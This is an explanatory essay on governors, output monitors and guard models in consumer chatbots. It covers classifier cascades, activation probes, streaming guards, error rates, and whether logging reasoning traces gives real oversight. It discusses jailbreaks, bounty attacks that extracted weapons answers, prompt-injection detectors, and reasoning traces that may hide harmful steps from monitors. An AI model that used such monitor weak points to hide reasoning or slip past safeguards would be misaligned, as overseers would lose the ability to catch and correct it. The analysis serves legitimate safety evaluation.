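# Governors and output monitors in consumer AI, and whether logging an AI's thoughts is meaningful oversight

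## What a governor is, and the claim to be tested

A governor in consumer AI is a layer, separate from the AI's main task, that reviews the system's inputs or outputs and can act on them, for example by blocking, changing, recording or reporting a reply. Makers of chatbots and AI companions offer governors as safety measures, and some say they also log the AI's "thoughts" and protect the logs with cryptography. Oversight here means that someone responsible can know what a system does, judge it, and stop or correct it. Whether a governor with a log makes this possible depends on how the governor works, how often it errs, what the logged text actually is, and who reads it.

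### How a chatbot produces text

A chatbot is built around a language model, a program that has learned patterns from very large amounts of text and uses them to continue whatever text it receives. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the conversation so far, the model computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The software picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again. A three-hundred-word reply takes several hundred rounds, so the first words can appear on the user's screen well before the model has generated the rest.

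The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes models from systems. In its example, GPT-5 is a model, whereas ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other applications. When building a system, developers may also add a filter that detects and blocks harmful inputs or outputs. A governor is part of the system in this sense, so the same model can run under a strict governor in one product and under none in another.

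Many recent models also write out intermediate steps before answering, which researchers call a chain of thought or reasoning trace. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* illustrates the difference with a riddle about something dark in the morning light that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. A system without reasoning steps answers "sugar cube" and defends the answer. A reasoning system goes through the riddle line by line, considers a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, finds that the pencil and candle fit badly, and settles on the coffee bean. The rejected guesses appear in the trace but not in the answer. When a company logs its AI's "thoughts", it is usually storing text of this kind.

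The trace consists of tokens like any other output, so a computer can store, search and score it. The design of the Transformer, which nearly all leading models use, also gives a technical reason to expect useful information in the trace. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains that information passes through the network's layers in one direction while the model computes a token. Only the written token can carry a result from the later layers back to the earlier ones, when the model computes the next token. A sufficiently long series of dependent steps therefore has to pass through the written text, which serves as working memory. The paper also calls reasoning traces incomplete representations and warns that a trace may contain only harmless-looking steps while the damaging ones stay inside the network. Experiments are needed to measure a trace's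 faithfulness, which is how far it reflects the computation that produced the answer.

### Where a second program can read

On a hosted service, every message and reply passes through the operator's computers, where a second program can read it. The program can check the user's message before the model receives it, and can check the reply before the user sees it if the operator holds the reply back until the check is finished. It can also read stored conversations seconds or weeks later. Checking a reply before it is shown can keep a dangerous answer from the user, while checking it afterwards can alert a person or lead to a suspended account, but by then the user has seen the text. Products that display a reply while the model is still generating it fall between these two cases, because the user may be reading the first sentence while the second program scores the third.

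The second program is usually a classifier, a model that scores a text for belonging to a category, such as harmful content. The part of a governor that reads generated content and judges it is the output monitor. It may only record or report its judgement, in which case another part of the system has to block or change the reply. Korbak and colleagues make the same distinction for reasoning traces. They describe a monitor as an automated system that reads the trace along with other relevant information and flags suspicious interactions. Whether the system then blocks a flagged response, replaces it with something safer, or passes it on for closer review is a separate choice.

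*Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) gives a more formal version and calls the separate model a guardian. The deployed model is a function *f* that turns a query *x* into a reply *y* = *f*(*x*). The guardian is a function *g* that classifies the same query as "safe" or as one of several kinds of risk. If *g*(*x*) is "safe", the user receives *y*. Otherwise, the user receives a fixed refusal.

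Written this way, the guardian and the model can conflict, because different people may have trained them for different purposes. Huang and colleagues complain that a guardian tuned to refuse will override a product that its maker meant to be more permissive. This guardian also reads only the query, *x*, and never the reply, *y*. A product with no other safeguard would have a governor, in the sense used here, but no output monitor, so its maker could truthfully advertise a governor even though nothing reviews the replies.

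### Neighbours of the governor

Safety training is the safeguard most similar to a governor. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* separates safeguards that developers build into a model's parameters from external ones that monitor and control the system while it runs. The main built-in method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's outputs and training makes highly rated kinds of output more likely. A model trained in this way may decline a request with no governor present. Its refusal comes from the same network, by the same token-by-token procedure, as every other reply, and a prompt that disguises the request can defeat it. A governor adds a useful second check by a different program, but that check is only as independent as its training and inputs make it, and a disguise that works on one model may well work on the other. A user who reads "I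 can't help with that" generally cannot tell whether the refusal came from the model or the governor.

A human moderator is different again. Engineers speak of a "human in the loop" when a person reviews and approves an action before the system carries it out. This is rarely possible in chat. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives chat applications with millions of users as its example of decisions that happen too quickly for human approval. People who do sit in the loop also show automation bias, a tendency to trust the system more than it deserves. For most conversations, "review" in a product description will mean review by a classifier, with a person involved only after a flag, if at all.

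A plain log is a file to which a system adds an entry for each event, normally with the time. It stores text without evaluating it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists logging among the actions open to a deployer that has identified a risk, alongside filtering or modifying content, flagging abnormal activity and shutting the system down. An investigator can work from a log later and a developer can use it to find faults, but logging does not change the conversation.

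Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, builds the same distinction into a classification of twenty mechanisms for governing AI systems in use, which he sorts into monitoring, verification and enforcement. He rates fifteen of them as already resting on commercial technology in production, but says this readiness holds only if the deployer, the company that runs the system, cooperates, and only against users of low to medium capability. The ratings are one researcher's judgement (a second rater checked seven and agreed exactly on five), but the limit does not depend on small differences in score. In a consumer product the deployer commonly runs the governor, keeps the log and writes the description of both, so controls that work well on users may do very little to constrain the deployer.

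### From steam engines to armed robots

The term "governor" comes from engineering. James Clerk Maxwell's *On Governors* (1868) defines it as the part of a machine that keeps the machine's speed nearly uniform despite changes in driving power or resistance. In James Watt's governor for steam engines, arms on a rotating shaft swing outwards as the engine speeds up and narrow the steam valve, which slows the engine. This is feedback, because the engine's speed determines the correction. The Clerk Maxwell Foundation compares the device to cruise control in a car and traces its name, through Latin, to the Greek for steersman.

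Ronald Arkin's laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology applied the word to weapons. In *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System*, Arkin, Ulam and Duncan (2009) cite Watt's invention as their inspiration and describe a component that sits between the part of a robot that proposes an action and the hardware that carries it out. When the robot proposes lethal force, the governor turns the available sensor and mission data into simple logical statements, such as "target is within the permitted zone", and checks them against stored prohibitions drawn from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. The governor suppresses any action that would violate a prohibition. If none applies, it must still confirm that the robot has a positive obligation to engage, and then search for a weapon and a release position that keep collateral damage within limits.

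In one simulation, a drone finds enemy soldiers gathered in a cemetery, inside a zone where it has authority to attack. The drone's controller orders a strike. The governor matches the cemetery to a rule that protects cultural property, stops the strike and reports the rule it applied.

A consumer governor that blocks replies is much closer to Arkin's governor, which permits or forbids a particular act, than to Watt's, which continually adjusts a quantity. Arkin and colleagues state as a major assumption that the robot can accurately tell its targets apart and measure its own uncertainty. If it can't, the rules can't be applied reliably. A chatbot's governor has the same weak point, because it depends on a classifier to tell harmful replies from harmless ones, and natural conversation has no boundaries as clear as those of a cemetery on a map.

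Both earlier governors could change what the machine did. A pen that only recorded the engine's speed would not have moved the steam valve, and a component that only recorded the order to strike the cemetery would not have stopped the strike. Likewise, a chatbot component that only records does not change what the chatbot does.

### The specimen claim

The following sentence is an illustration, composed for the purpose of analysis and not taken from any company's material:

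> "A governor reviews every reply, the AI's thoughts are logged, and the log is cryptographically protected."

A buyer, a parent or a regulator who finds it reassuring has probably taken it as an argument with five parts:

1. The governor reviews everything.
2. The governor catches harm.
3. The log shows the AI's real reasoning.
4. Nobody can alter the log.
5. Therefore someone oversees the product.

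The sentence itself lists only three activities (reviewing, logging and protecting) and no results. "Reviews every reply" describes coverage, and a classifier can score every reply a product generates while missing most of the harmful ones. The sentence also doesn't specify what the governor reads along with the reply. A reply that is harmless alone may be dangerous as an answer to a particular question, or as the fortieth message to a person in distress, and a governor that sees only single replies can't detect the difference. The second part therefore needs its own evidence, in the form of error rates, which the claim doesn't include.

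The third part depends on what "thoughts" means. If the log holds reasoning traces, which are text the model generated before its answer, the claim holds only if that text reflects how the answer came about. The fourth depends on what "cryptographically protected" means. It could refer to encryption, digital signatures or a hash chain (a log in which each entry carries a short fingerprint of the previous one), and these serve different purposes. Encryption, for instance, keeps outsiders from reading a file but does not by itself stop the key-holder from rewriting it. Even an unaltered log may be incomplete, because some entries may never have been written.

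These parts can fail separately. A product might have a governor that stops nearly all dangerous replies but a worthless log, or a perfectly preserved log but a governor that stops nothing. Even if the other four premises all hold, the conclusion does not follow, because none of them mentions a person, and someone has to be able to read the record, recognise what is wrong in it and change what the product does. The conclusion may also still hold if some premises are weakened. Financial auditors, for example, work from samples, and a competent outside reviewer with real authority might oversee a product adequately without a governor that reads every reply.

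Each part therefore needs its own test. The first two depend on how governors are built, how engineers measure the governors' errors, and what happens after a governor raises a flag. The third calls for experiments that compare models' reasoning traces with their behaviour. The fourth depends on what a given cryptographic technique proves, and against whom. The last depends on who has access to the log and what power they have to act on it.

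## How a governor is built

A governor's position in the path of a message determines what it can read and what it can still prevent. Suppose a user attaches a document in a chat app and asks a question about it. Before the full answer is on the screen, the app may check the input, let the model generate text, check that text as it appears, decide whether it is acceptable, and act on the decision.

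### The path of one message

The app first assembles everything the model will read, which is usually much more than the latest message. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, a help page for users of Anthropic's Claude chatbot, explains that the company's classifiers run on every request and also review memory, files, web search results and material from connected services. Text the user never typed, such as a paragraph in an attached document, can therefore set off a safeguard.

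The input check does not have to delay the answer. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a guard model that receives the user's prompt at the same time as the chatbot. The guard labels the prompt safe, unsafe or potentially controversial, and the surrounding software uses the label to decide whether to interrupt the conversation. If the conversation continues, the software sends each token of the reply to the guard as soon as the chatbot produces it.

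*FreoStream* (2026), a paper on guards of this type, gives a formal version of the output check. After the *t*-th token, the guard takes the user's query *x* and the reply so far, *y*₁ to *y*ₜ, and returns two values:

(*r*ₜ, *a*ₜ) = *g*(*x*, *y*₁ … *y*ₜ)

The first value, *r*ₜ, is the judgement ("safe" or "unsafe") and the second, *a*ₜ, is the action ("continue" or "block"). The reply ends at the first "unsafe" judgement. In practice, a classifier usually produces a score, and an engineer chooses the threshold at which the score counts as unsafe. A lower threshold stops more harmful replies but also more harmless ones.

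What happens after a classifier declines a request depends on the product. When a developer's software sends the request to Claude, it receives a normal response with the stop reason "refusal", and usually a category such as "cyber" or "bio", according to Anthropic's developer documentation, *Refusals and fallback*. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* explains that a refusal by the model itself arrives as ordinary text. The company running the app can therefore tell the two apart if it checks the stop reason. Anthropic warns that monitoring based only on error rates will miss classifier refusals, because they count as successful responses.

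### What a governor can read

Designs differ most in what they give the governor to read.

| What the governor reads | What this makes possible | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The input | Stopping a request before the model answers | A harmless-looking request can still lead to a harmful reply |
| The reply alone | Catching openly harmful text, whatever prompted it | The meaning of a reply often depends on the question |
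| The whole exchange | Judging the reply as an answer to that question | More text to process, often with a larger and costlier classifier |
| The reasoning trace | Noticing a harmful plan before the answer appears | The trace may not reflect the computation behind the answer |
| Internal activations | Screening everything at almost no extra cost | Only whoever runs the model has access to them |

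Activations are the numbers that each layer of a neural network produces while it processes a token. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads these numbers instead of the text. The maker of a companion app often rents its model from another company and receives only text, in which case its own governor can't use a probe. Some guards need only text, including the one in *Predict, Don't React* (2026). A probe also works only with the model whose activations it learned from. Retraining that model may disable safeguards inside it. Ansari finds that such fine-tuning removes the internal parts of enforcement mechanisms, whereas controls that the platform runs outside the model can survive.

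Access to the reasoning trace varies in a similar way. Anthropic shows developers summaries of Claude's reasoning, and its classifiers block requests for the model to write out that reasoning in its reply. A developer who logs "the AI's thoughts" may therefore be storing a summary, while a monitor inside Anthropic could read the original.

### Judging an unfinished reply

Most chat products show a reply while the model is still writing it, so a governor designed to stop harmful words before the user reads them has to evaluate incomplete text. For example, a reply might begin "You should stop taking your medication", and the next words might be "today" or "only if your doctor agrees". If the governor checks the reply right after "medication", it must either let through a sentence that may be dangerous or cut off one that may be sensible.

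Checking after every token gives the earliest warning, but the guard has to judge incomplete text. *SentGuard* (2026) attributes the unstable decisions and frequent false positives of token-level guards to this problem. Its own guard waits for a complete sentence, checks it while the model writes the next one, and releases only text that has passed. If a model writes fifty tokens a second, holding back a twenty-five-token sentence delays the first visible text by about half a second, plus the time for the check.

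*Predict, Don't React* describes StreamGuard, a guard that forecasts how harmful the likely continuations of a partial reply are instead of waiting for an explicit violation. In the paper's streaming test, it intervened on time more often and missed fewer unsafe replies than a comparable guard trained to find the point where a reply becomes unsafe. However, when StreamGuard stops a reply early, the log contains only a harmless-looking beginning, so a later reader can't check whether the rest would have been harmful.

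A governor can stop a reply partway through, but only the app can delete the text already on the screen. When a refusal interrupts a reply, Anthropic tells developers to treat the partial text as incomplete and discard it. If a second model takes over, a reply requested in one piece leaves out the first model's partial text. In a streamed reply, the second model continues from that text, so the user can end up with one answer written by two models. The developer also has to remove the refused turn from the conversation history or rephrase it, because Anthropic says that continuing without doing so leads to further refusals.

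### What a governor can do

Blocking is the simplest action. The governor withholds the reply or cuts it off partway, and the app displays a refusal. Rewriting is gentler, but it works only if the app has not yet shown the reply, since a corrected sentence is little use to someone who has already read the original.

A governor can also send the request to a different model. When classifiers flag a cybersecurity request to Claude Opus 5 or Opus 5.5, the app may run it again on the less capable Opus 4.8, according to Anthropic. Certain biology requests move from Opus 5.5 to Opus 5. Switching to a weaker model is meant to limit potential damage while still giving users who were flagged by mistake an answer, though a lower-quality one. The app notifies the user of the switch, labels the answer with the model that produced it, and stays on the weaker model until the user changes it back. If the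 user has turned off automatic switching, a flagged request pauses the conversation.

Rerouting can also happen without the user's knowledge. WinBuzzer (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had apologised for a safeguard on Claude Fable 5 that left users to infer why an answer had changed. The company then made the switch visible. A governor that silently lowers answer quality is hard for outsiders to detect, because the product keeps replying and they have no refusals to count.

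Other actions leave the reply as it is. The app may show the user a warning, such as a notice beside the answer, or the governor may only record its score. The governor may also alert someone, such as a reviewer at the company, a parent or, in some cases, the police. Recording and alerting can both use a slow classifier, but they require someone to respond.

### Constitutional Classifiers++

*Constitutional Classifiers++*, by Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), gives the most detailed public account of a governor for a large consumer product. They all work at Anthropic, so the results are the company's own measurements. The system tries to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It mainly defends against users who try "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards. A universal jailbreak works on most questions in a field, so it is far more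 useful to an attacker than one that works once.

Constitutional Classifiers are named for their training method. As Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains, the company writes a "constitution" of plain-language rules about what is allowed, such as helping with college chemistry homework, and what isn't. It then generates artificial examples from the rules and trains classifiers on them. The first generation, published in 2025, used one classifier for the input and another for the output. It cut the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4% but increased computing costs by 23.7%. Later testing found that the output classifier, which read replies in isolation, could miss disguised content.

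#### The exchange classifier and the cascade

The researchers first replaced the input classifier with an exchange classifier. It scores the prompt alone, then scores the response in small batches of tokens as the model writes, reading each batch in the context of the conversation. This made the old output classifier optional, and they tested the exchange classifier without it. Because the new classifier was larger than the old output classifier, the system used 50% more compute than the last generation.

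To reduce the computing required, Cunningham and colleagues arranged two classifiers in a cascade. A small one checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger one, which makes the decision. The first stage can have a low threshold because a false alarm adds only a little computing, whereas a missed attack never reaches the second stage. The researchers therefore set the threshold to catch the vast majority of attacks in their internal test data, which sent about 10% of traffic to the second stage.

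#### The activation probe

The second reduction in compute came from replacing the small first-stage classifier with a probe. The chatbot computes its activations anyway, so the probe needs only one multiplication and addition for each number in them. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on all layers needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion, or roughly twenty thousand times as many.

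Let *h*ₜ be the list of activations at token *t*. The probe multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and adds a constant *b*:

*z*ₜ = *w* · *h*ₜ + *b*

*p*ₜ = σ(*z*ₜ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*ₜ))

The raw score *z*ₜ, called a logit, can be any number. The function σ turns it into an estimated probability that the exchange is harmful. A logit of 0 corresponds to 50%, a logit of 2 to about 88%, and a logit of −2 to about 12%.

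A single odd token can produce a very high score in a harmless conversation. During training, the researchers therefore averaged the logits over a sliding window of 16 tokens:

*z̄*ₜ = (*z*ₜ + *z*ₜ₋₁ + … + *z*ₜ₋₁₅) / 16

Suppose fifteen tokens score −2 and one scores 8. Alone, the last token would give a probability above 99.9%. The average of all sixteen scores is about −1.4, or roughly 20%, so the isolated spike no longer looks alarming. When the probe is in use, a running average replaces the window. Each new score is blended into the previous average, so the computer needs to store only one number between tokens.

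Training is also difficult because each example carries one label for the entire exchange, while the probe has to score every token. If two conversations share a harmless opening and only one later turns harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards 50% throughout the opening, since the same words appear once with a "harmful" label and once with a "harmless" one. Cunningham and colleagues weight each position in proportion to e^(*z̄*ₜ), so positions with high scores count most. The probe can then rate the opening as harmless without much penalty. In a harmless conversation, the same weighting heavily penalizes a confident alarm, which suits a system where one flag cuts off everything that follows. In tests with smoothing and weighting switched on and off, using both let the fewest attacks through.

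#### The combined score

In the final system, the probe watches every exchange. When its score passes a threshold, an external classifier, which Anthropic trained from its small Claude Haiku 4.5 model, reads the exchange too. The system then combines their logits:

*z*(final) = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier)

For example, if the probe gives 2 and the classifier −3, the result is −0.25, or about 44%. Combining them helps because they tend to make different mistakes. On a collection of past attacks, the probe's scores agreed less with the external classifier's than two external classifiers' scores did with each other. The gain may be slightly overstated because the researchers chose the best mixing weights for these comparisons on the same data they used to measure it.

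Anthropic ran the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. This was a shadow deployment, in which classifiers score conversations without affecting the replies. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic for a second look, and the full system flagged 0.05%, which would be refused in live use. A company with a similar design could advertise that it "reviews every reply", even though the probe would be the only check on more than nine in ten exchanges.

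#### Results and limits

To test robustness, Cunningham and colleagues offered bounties to outside attackers, who had to extract detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. A language model graded the answers against checklists. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it extracted answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

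| System | Computing cost (last generation = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 in 226,000 attempts | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 attempts | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 attempts | 0.050% |

The computing required fell more than 40-fold from the exchange classifier to the final system, and Anthropic puts the remaining overhead at roughly 1% of computing. This matters because companies that make consumer products are always tempted to check less when a governor uses a lot of computing.

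The drop in refusals is smaller than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% measured for the original system in 2025. Their own version of the earlier design refused only 0.073%, so the more comparable reduction is about a third. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two intermediate ones. Anthropic describes the 0.05% as refusals "on harmless queries", but the paper defines it as a share of all queries. The paper doesn't report how many of the flagged requests were dangerous, or how many dangerous ones passed.

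Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, and none found a universal jailbreak that answered all eight questions at half the detail of an unprotected model. The evidence that it is more robust than its predecessors is weaker, because it rests on one successful attack in 198,000 attempts. At the previous generation's rate, that many attempts would have produced about four successes, and chance alone would give one or none roughly one time in nine. Changes to the bounties and questions between rounds also make the comparison less reliable. Bounty participants found no universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, but expert testers outside the programme eventually did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

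The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the external classifiers did, which is a problem for students and researchers. When comparing probes and classifiers, the researchers also cut conversations to 20,000 tokens, perhaps 15,000 words, but a companion chat can run much longer over weeks. Most importantly for consumer products, every test concerned weapons. A company could use the same architecture to detect encouragement of self-harm, but it would need new rules, training data and measurements.

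### Repairing the answer

Blocking a reply leaves the user with nothing, so some designers try to save the answer. PLLuM is a family of Polish language models that six research institutions developed with government funding. The paper *PLLuM* (Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues, 2025) describes the models' governor, Guard, as a proxy that handles every request on its way to the model and every reply on its way back. Guard replaces names, addresses and other personal details with placeholders before it applies its filters. A keyword filter catches slurs and other banned expressions, and three classifiers look for harmful content, erotic content and verbal aggression.

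Guard's response to a violation depends on how the app delivers the reply. If Guard can hold back the whole answer, it sends the model a repair prompt, an instruction to revise or remove the offending passage, and checks the new version before delivering it. In streaming mode, Guard releases the reply one sentence at a time. Because the user may already have read earlier sentences, Guard doesn't attempt a correction. It stops at the first violation and shows a refusal message.

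An independent ethics board wrote 1,600 test items for Guard, of which 1,000 called for a refusal. On adversarial prompts, which are written to provoke a failure, Guard caught 92% of the violations, and 97% of its flags were correct. Its individual classifiers were less consistent, and the one for aggression found only 68% of the aggressive texts in its own test. These scores measure how well Guard sorts content. Kocoń and colleagues don't separately measure the quality of the repaired answers.

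When a governor has the model repair a draft, an investigator would need a log of the original draft, the repair prompt and the final version. If the operator stores only the delivered text, the log will show acceptable answers even if the model regularly writes harmful drafts.

### Advising the model

The guardian described by Huang and colleagues in the previous section refuses on the model's behalf. Their alternative lets the model answer but gives it advice first. The guardian reads the query *x* and produces a risk label and a short explanation. The system puts the explanation in front of the query and gives the combined text to the model:

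*y* = *f*(advice + *x*)

In one of the paper's examples, the guardian's advice steers a request for creative writing towards a romantic, non-explicit story, whereas a blocking guardian would have refused the request. The guardian can also give advice on harmless queries. If someone asks for the live weather in Paris, the advice can be that the model has no access to current data and shouldn't invent any.

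Their guardian, GuardAdvisor, correctly recognised 95% of harmless and 86% of harmful queries in a test set of 8,774. Llama-Guard-3, an open guard model from Meta, recognised 96% of the harmful queries but only 57% of the harmless ones, so as a blocker it would have refused more than two in five legitimate requests. GuardAdvisor's balance is a little surprising. It misses about one harmful query in seven, though an adviser could be more sensitive than a blocker because a false alarm does less harm when the model can still answer.

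The guardian adds little delay. It needs less than 5% of the model's computing time, and the two can start together. If the guardian produces advice, the system interrupts the model and restarts it with that advice. In a simulation without the parallel start, total delay rose by 2 to 3% when one query in a thousand was harmful, and by 8 to 10% when one in ten was.

The harder problem is that advice leaves the final decision with the model. A jailbreak that gets the model to ignore its training might also get it to ignore the advice. Huang and colleagues compared replies with and without GuardAdvisor's advice. The replies with advice were better in 69% of comparisons for honesty and 63% for coping with typing errors and other noise. This is good evidence that advice makes a chatbot more helpful, but it doesn't measure how often a model with advice still answers a dangerous request. A product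 could back up the adviser with a separate output monitor that can block replies.

### Guards that read a written policy

Engineers train most classifiers on thousands of examples that they have labeled according to a policy. The classifier learns to reproduce the pattern in the labels but is not given the policy itself, so engineers have to retrain it when the policy changes. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents a model that takes both a written policy and the content to judge, reasons through the policy, and returns a verdict. The *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* calls this approach "bring-your-own-policy". OpenAI released the model in October 2025 in two sizes, with 120 billion and 20 billion parameters, and anyone may download, modify and use both.

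This flexibility suits a small app maker that has clear rules but few labelled examples. Verdicts are also easier to inspect because the guard writes out its reasoning. A log of "thoughts" from such a product could contain the guard's reasoning about a reply, the chatbot's reasoning before it, or both, and each is useful for answering different questions.

Accuracy is still a concern. Maginative's *OpenAI Releases Open-Weight Safety Models That Rewrite Policy Rules on the Fly* reports that the 120-billion-parameter version scored 46.3% on OpenAI's internal test, while the much larger GPT-5 scored 43.2%. The test is strict because the guard has to judge each text under several policies at once, and one mistake makes the whole answer wrong. But OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can do better.

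The other disadvantage is the amount of computing required. OpenAI uses a similar internal tool, Safety Reasoner, and says that safety reasoning has taken up to 16% of total computing in some recent launches. For biology and self-harm, small classifiers first pick out the relevant content, in a cascade like Anthropic's. In some cases Safety Reasoner also runs asynchronously, so the user can read the reply before the review is finished. Both arrangements are sensible, but a parent who is told that a reasoning model "reviews" conversations still doesn't know which conversations it reads, or whether it reads them in time.

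In March 2026, OpenAI added ready-made policies for teenage users, with input from the children's advocacy organisation Common Sense Media and others. The policies cover graphic violence, graphic sexual content, harmful body ideals, dangerous challenges, romantic or violent roleplay, and age-restricted goods. OpenAI says in *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) that developers can use them to filter content in real time or analyse it later, and recommends adapting them to each product. Two apps can therefore run the same guard model under different rules, and one may block a romantic roleplay that the other only adds to a report.

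## How a governor's errors are measured

A governor can fail by letting a harmful exchange through or by flagging a harmless one. To count these errors, testers run the governor on exchanges that someone has already labelled harmful or harmless under a written policy, then compare its results with the labels.

### Recall, false positive rate and precision

Recall is the share of harmful exchanges that the governor flags. If a test contains 200 harmful exchanges and the governor flags 180, its recall is 90%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless exchanges that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged exchanges that are harmful. The false positive rate matters most to a user with an innocent question, while precision matters most to the reviewer who opens a flagged conversation.

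Researchers often combine precision and recall into one number, F1. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, a comparison of 18 guard models, use the standard formula:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only when both are high, but a middling score doesn't show which of them is weak.

The threshold determines how a governor's errors divide between missed harm and false alarms. Suppose five harmful replies score 0.95, 0.90, 0.70, 0.60 and 0.30, and five harmless ones score 0.65, 0.50, 0.35, 0.10 and 0.05. With a threshold of 0.80, the governor catches two of the harmful replies and flags no harmless ones. At 0.55 it catches four and flags one harmless reply. To catch all five, it needs a threshold of 0.30 or lower, and it then flags at least three harmless replies.

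Real detectors can flag far too much or far too little. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) compares detectors of prompt injection, which is text planted to override a model's instructions. A detector from Deepset caught 99.8% of attacks but also flagged 82.4% of harmless prompts. One from ProtectAI flagged only 4.2% of harmless prompts but caught 8% of indirect injections and none of the plainly harmful requests. When a language model acted as the judge, changing its instructions worked much like moving a threshold. Across four versions of the instructions, recall ranged from 11%, with a false positive rate of 1.4%, to 93%, with a false positive rate of 18.9%.

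Retraining can reduce one kind of error without increasing the other. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes a guard for chatbot replies and reports that corrective training cut the share of harmful cases that the guard missed on one test from 23.9% to 7.9%. The false positive rate barely moved, from 27.7% to 27.0%. The figures for missed harm alone would not show that the guard still flags more than a quarter of the harmless cases in that test.

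### When harm is rare

Suppose a chatbot handles 1,000,000 exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. Its governor has a recall of 90%, so it catches 90 and misses 10. Its false positive rate is 0.5%, so it also flags about 5,000 of the 999,900 harmless exchanges. Of the roughly 5,090 flagged exchanges, only 1.8% are harmful.

| | False positive rate 0.5% | False positive rate 0.05% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful exchanges caught | 90 | 90 |
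| Harmful exchanges missed | 10 | 10 |
| Harmless exchanges flagged | about 5,000 | about 500 |
| All flags | about 5,090 | about 590 |
| Precision | 1.8% | 15% |
| Review time at three minutes per flag | about 255 hours | about 30 hours |

If *h* is the share of exchanges that are harmful, *r* the recall and *f* the false positive rate, then:

precision = *rh* / (*rh* + *f*(1 − *h*))

Precision therefore depends on what share of exchanges are harmful, as well as on the governor. If 1% of exchanges were harmful instead of 0.01%, about 65% of the flags from the governor with a 0.5% false positive rate would be correct.

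At a false positive rate of 0.5%, human reviewers open about 57 flagged conversations for each harmful one, compared with between six and seven at 0.05%. A reviewer who has dismissed fifty harmless conversations may well dismiss the next one too quickly. The guard's explanation may not help much. Wu and colleagues compared the passages that guards cited as evidence with those in the test's answer key, and on final replies even the best guard scored under 14% for overlap. At the 0.5% rate, if the app sent every flag straight to a parent, about 98 in 100 alerts would be about harmless conversations.

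The example keeps recall at 90% in both columns, which would usually take a better classifier. A company that gets to 0.05% only by raising the threshold will probably catch fewer harmful exchanges. If recall fell to 60%, reviewers would receive about 560 flags, and the governor would miss 40 harmful exchanges instead of 10.

### Flag rates on live traffic

A company can easily count its flags, but it can't calculate its false positive rate without finding out which flags were wrong. The flag rate is the share of all traffic that the governor flags, rightly or wrongly:

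flag rate = *rh* + *f*(1 − *h*)

Cunningham and colleagues report a flag rate of 0.05% for live traffic to Claude, which could come from very different governors. If no exchanges were harmful, the false positive rate would be 0.05%. If 0.05% were harmful, the governor could be perfect. If 0.5% were harmful, the governor could have raised no false alarms but missed nine harmful exchanges in ten. A low flag rate limits how much needless blocking there can be, but it doesn't show how much harm the governor missed.

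On some services, most flags are right. *Baszta* (2026), a paper on a Polish safety classifier, cites a test of the Bielik Guard model on real user traffic. The model flagged 2.83% of inputs with a precision of 77.7%, so its false alarms made up only about 0.6% of the traffic. Two other guards had precisions of 31.6% and 11.4%.

Recall on live traffic is much harder to measure, because nobody has a list of the exchanges that the governor missed. In the example above, 10 harmful exchanges are among the nearly 995,000 that it didn't flag. Reviewers who read 10,000 of these at random would have about a one in ten chance of finding any of the 10 harmful ones.

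Testers therefore usually measure recall on fixed sets with a much higher share of harmful cases than ordinary traffic. The higher share also inflates precision and F1. The governor with 90% recall and a 0.5% false positive rate would have an F1 of 94% on a test that was half harmful, but below 4% on the million exchanges in the example. One test set in *Baszta* is 43.7% harmful. Another is entirely harmful, so a guard that flagged everything would get a perfect score on it. *Baszta* warns that guard rankings from such sets don't carry over to live traffic.

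### What seven cases establish

Small tests can produce perfect scores. In *Beyond Static Sandboxing*, Sidik and Rokach (2026) describe a governor that limits which tools an AI agent may use. They added Llama Guard 3 as an optional filter for the agent's written replies and tested it on seven replies. It flagged all four dangerous replies and none of the three harmless ones, which the paper correctly reports as a 100% detection rate and a 0% false positive rate.

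A much worse filter could have produced the same result. If its true recall were 40%, the chance of catching four out of four would be 0.4⁴, or 2.6%. The lower end of an exact 95% confidence interval is the recall at which this chance is 2.5%, which is just under 40%. The same calculation for the harmless replies gives a false positive rate of up to 71%. A filter that wrongly flagged 70% of harmless replies would pass three in a row 2.7% of the time.

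When a test of *n* cases produces no errors, the upper limit for the true error rate is:

1 − 0.025^(1/*n*)

A governor must catch 36 harmful cases without a miss to support a claim that its recall is above 90%, and 368 to support a claim that it is above 99%. To show that the false positive rate is below 0.05%, a maker would need roughly 7,400 harmless exchanges without a false alarm.

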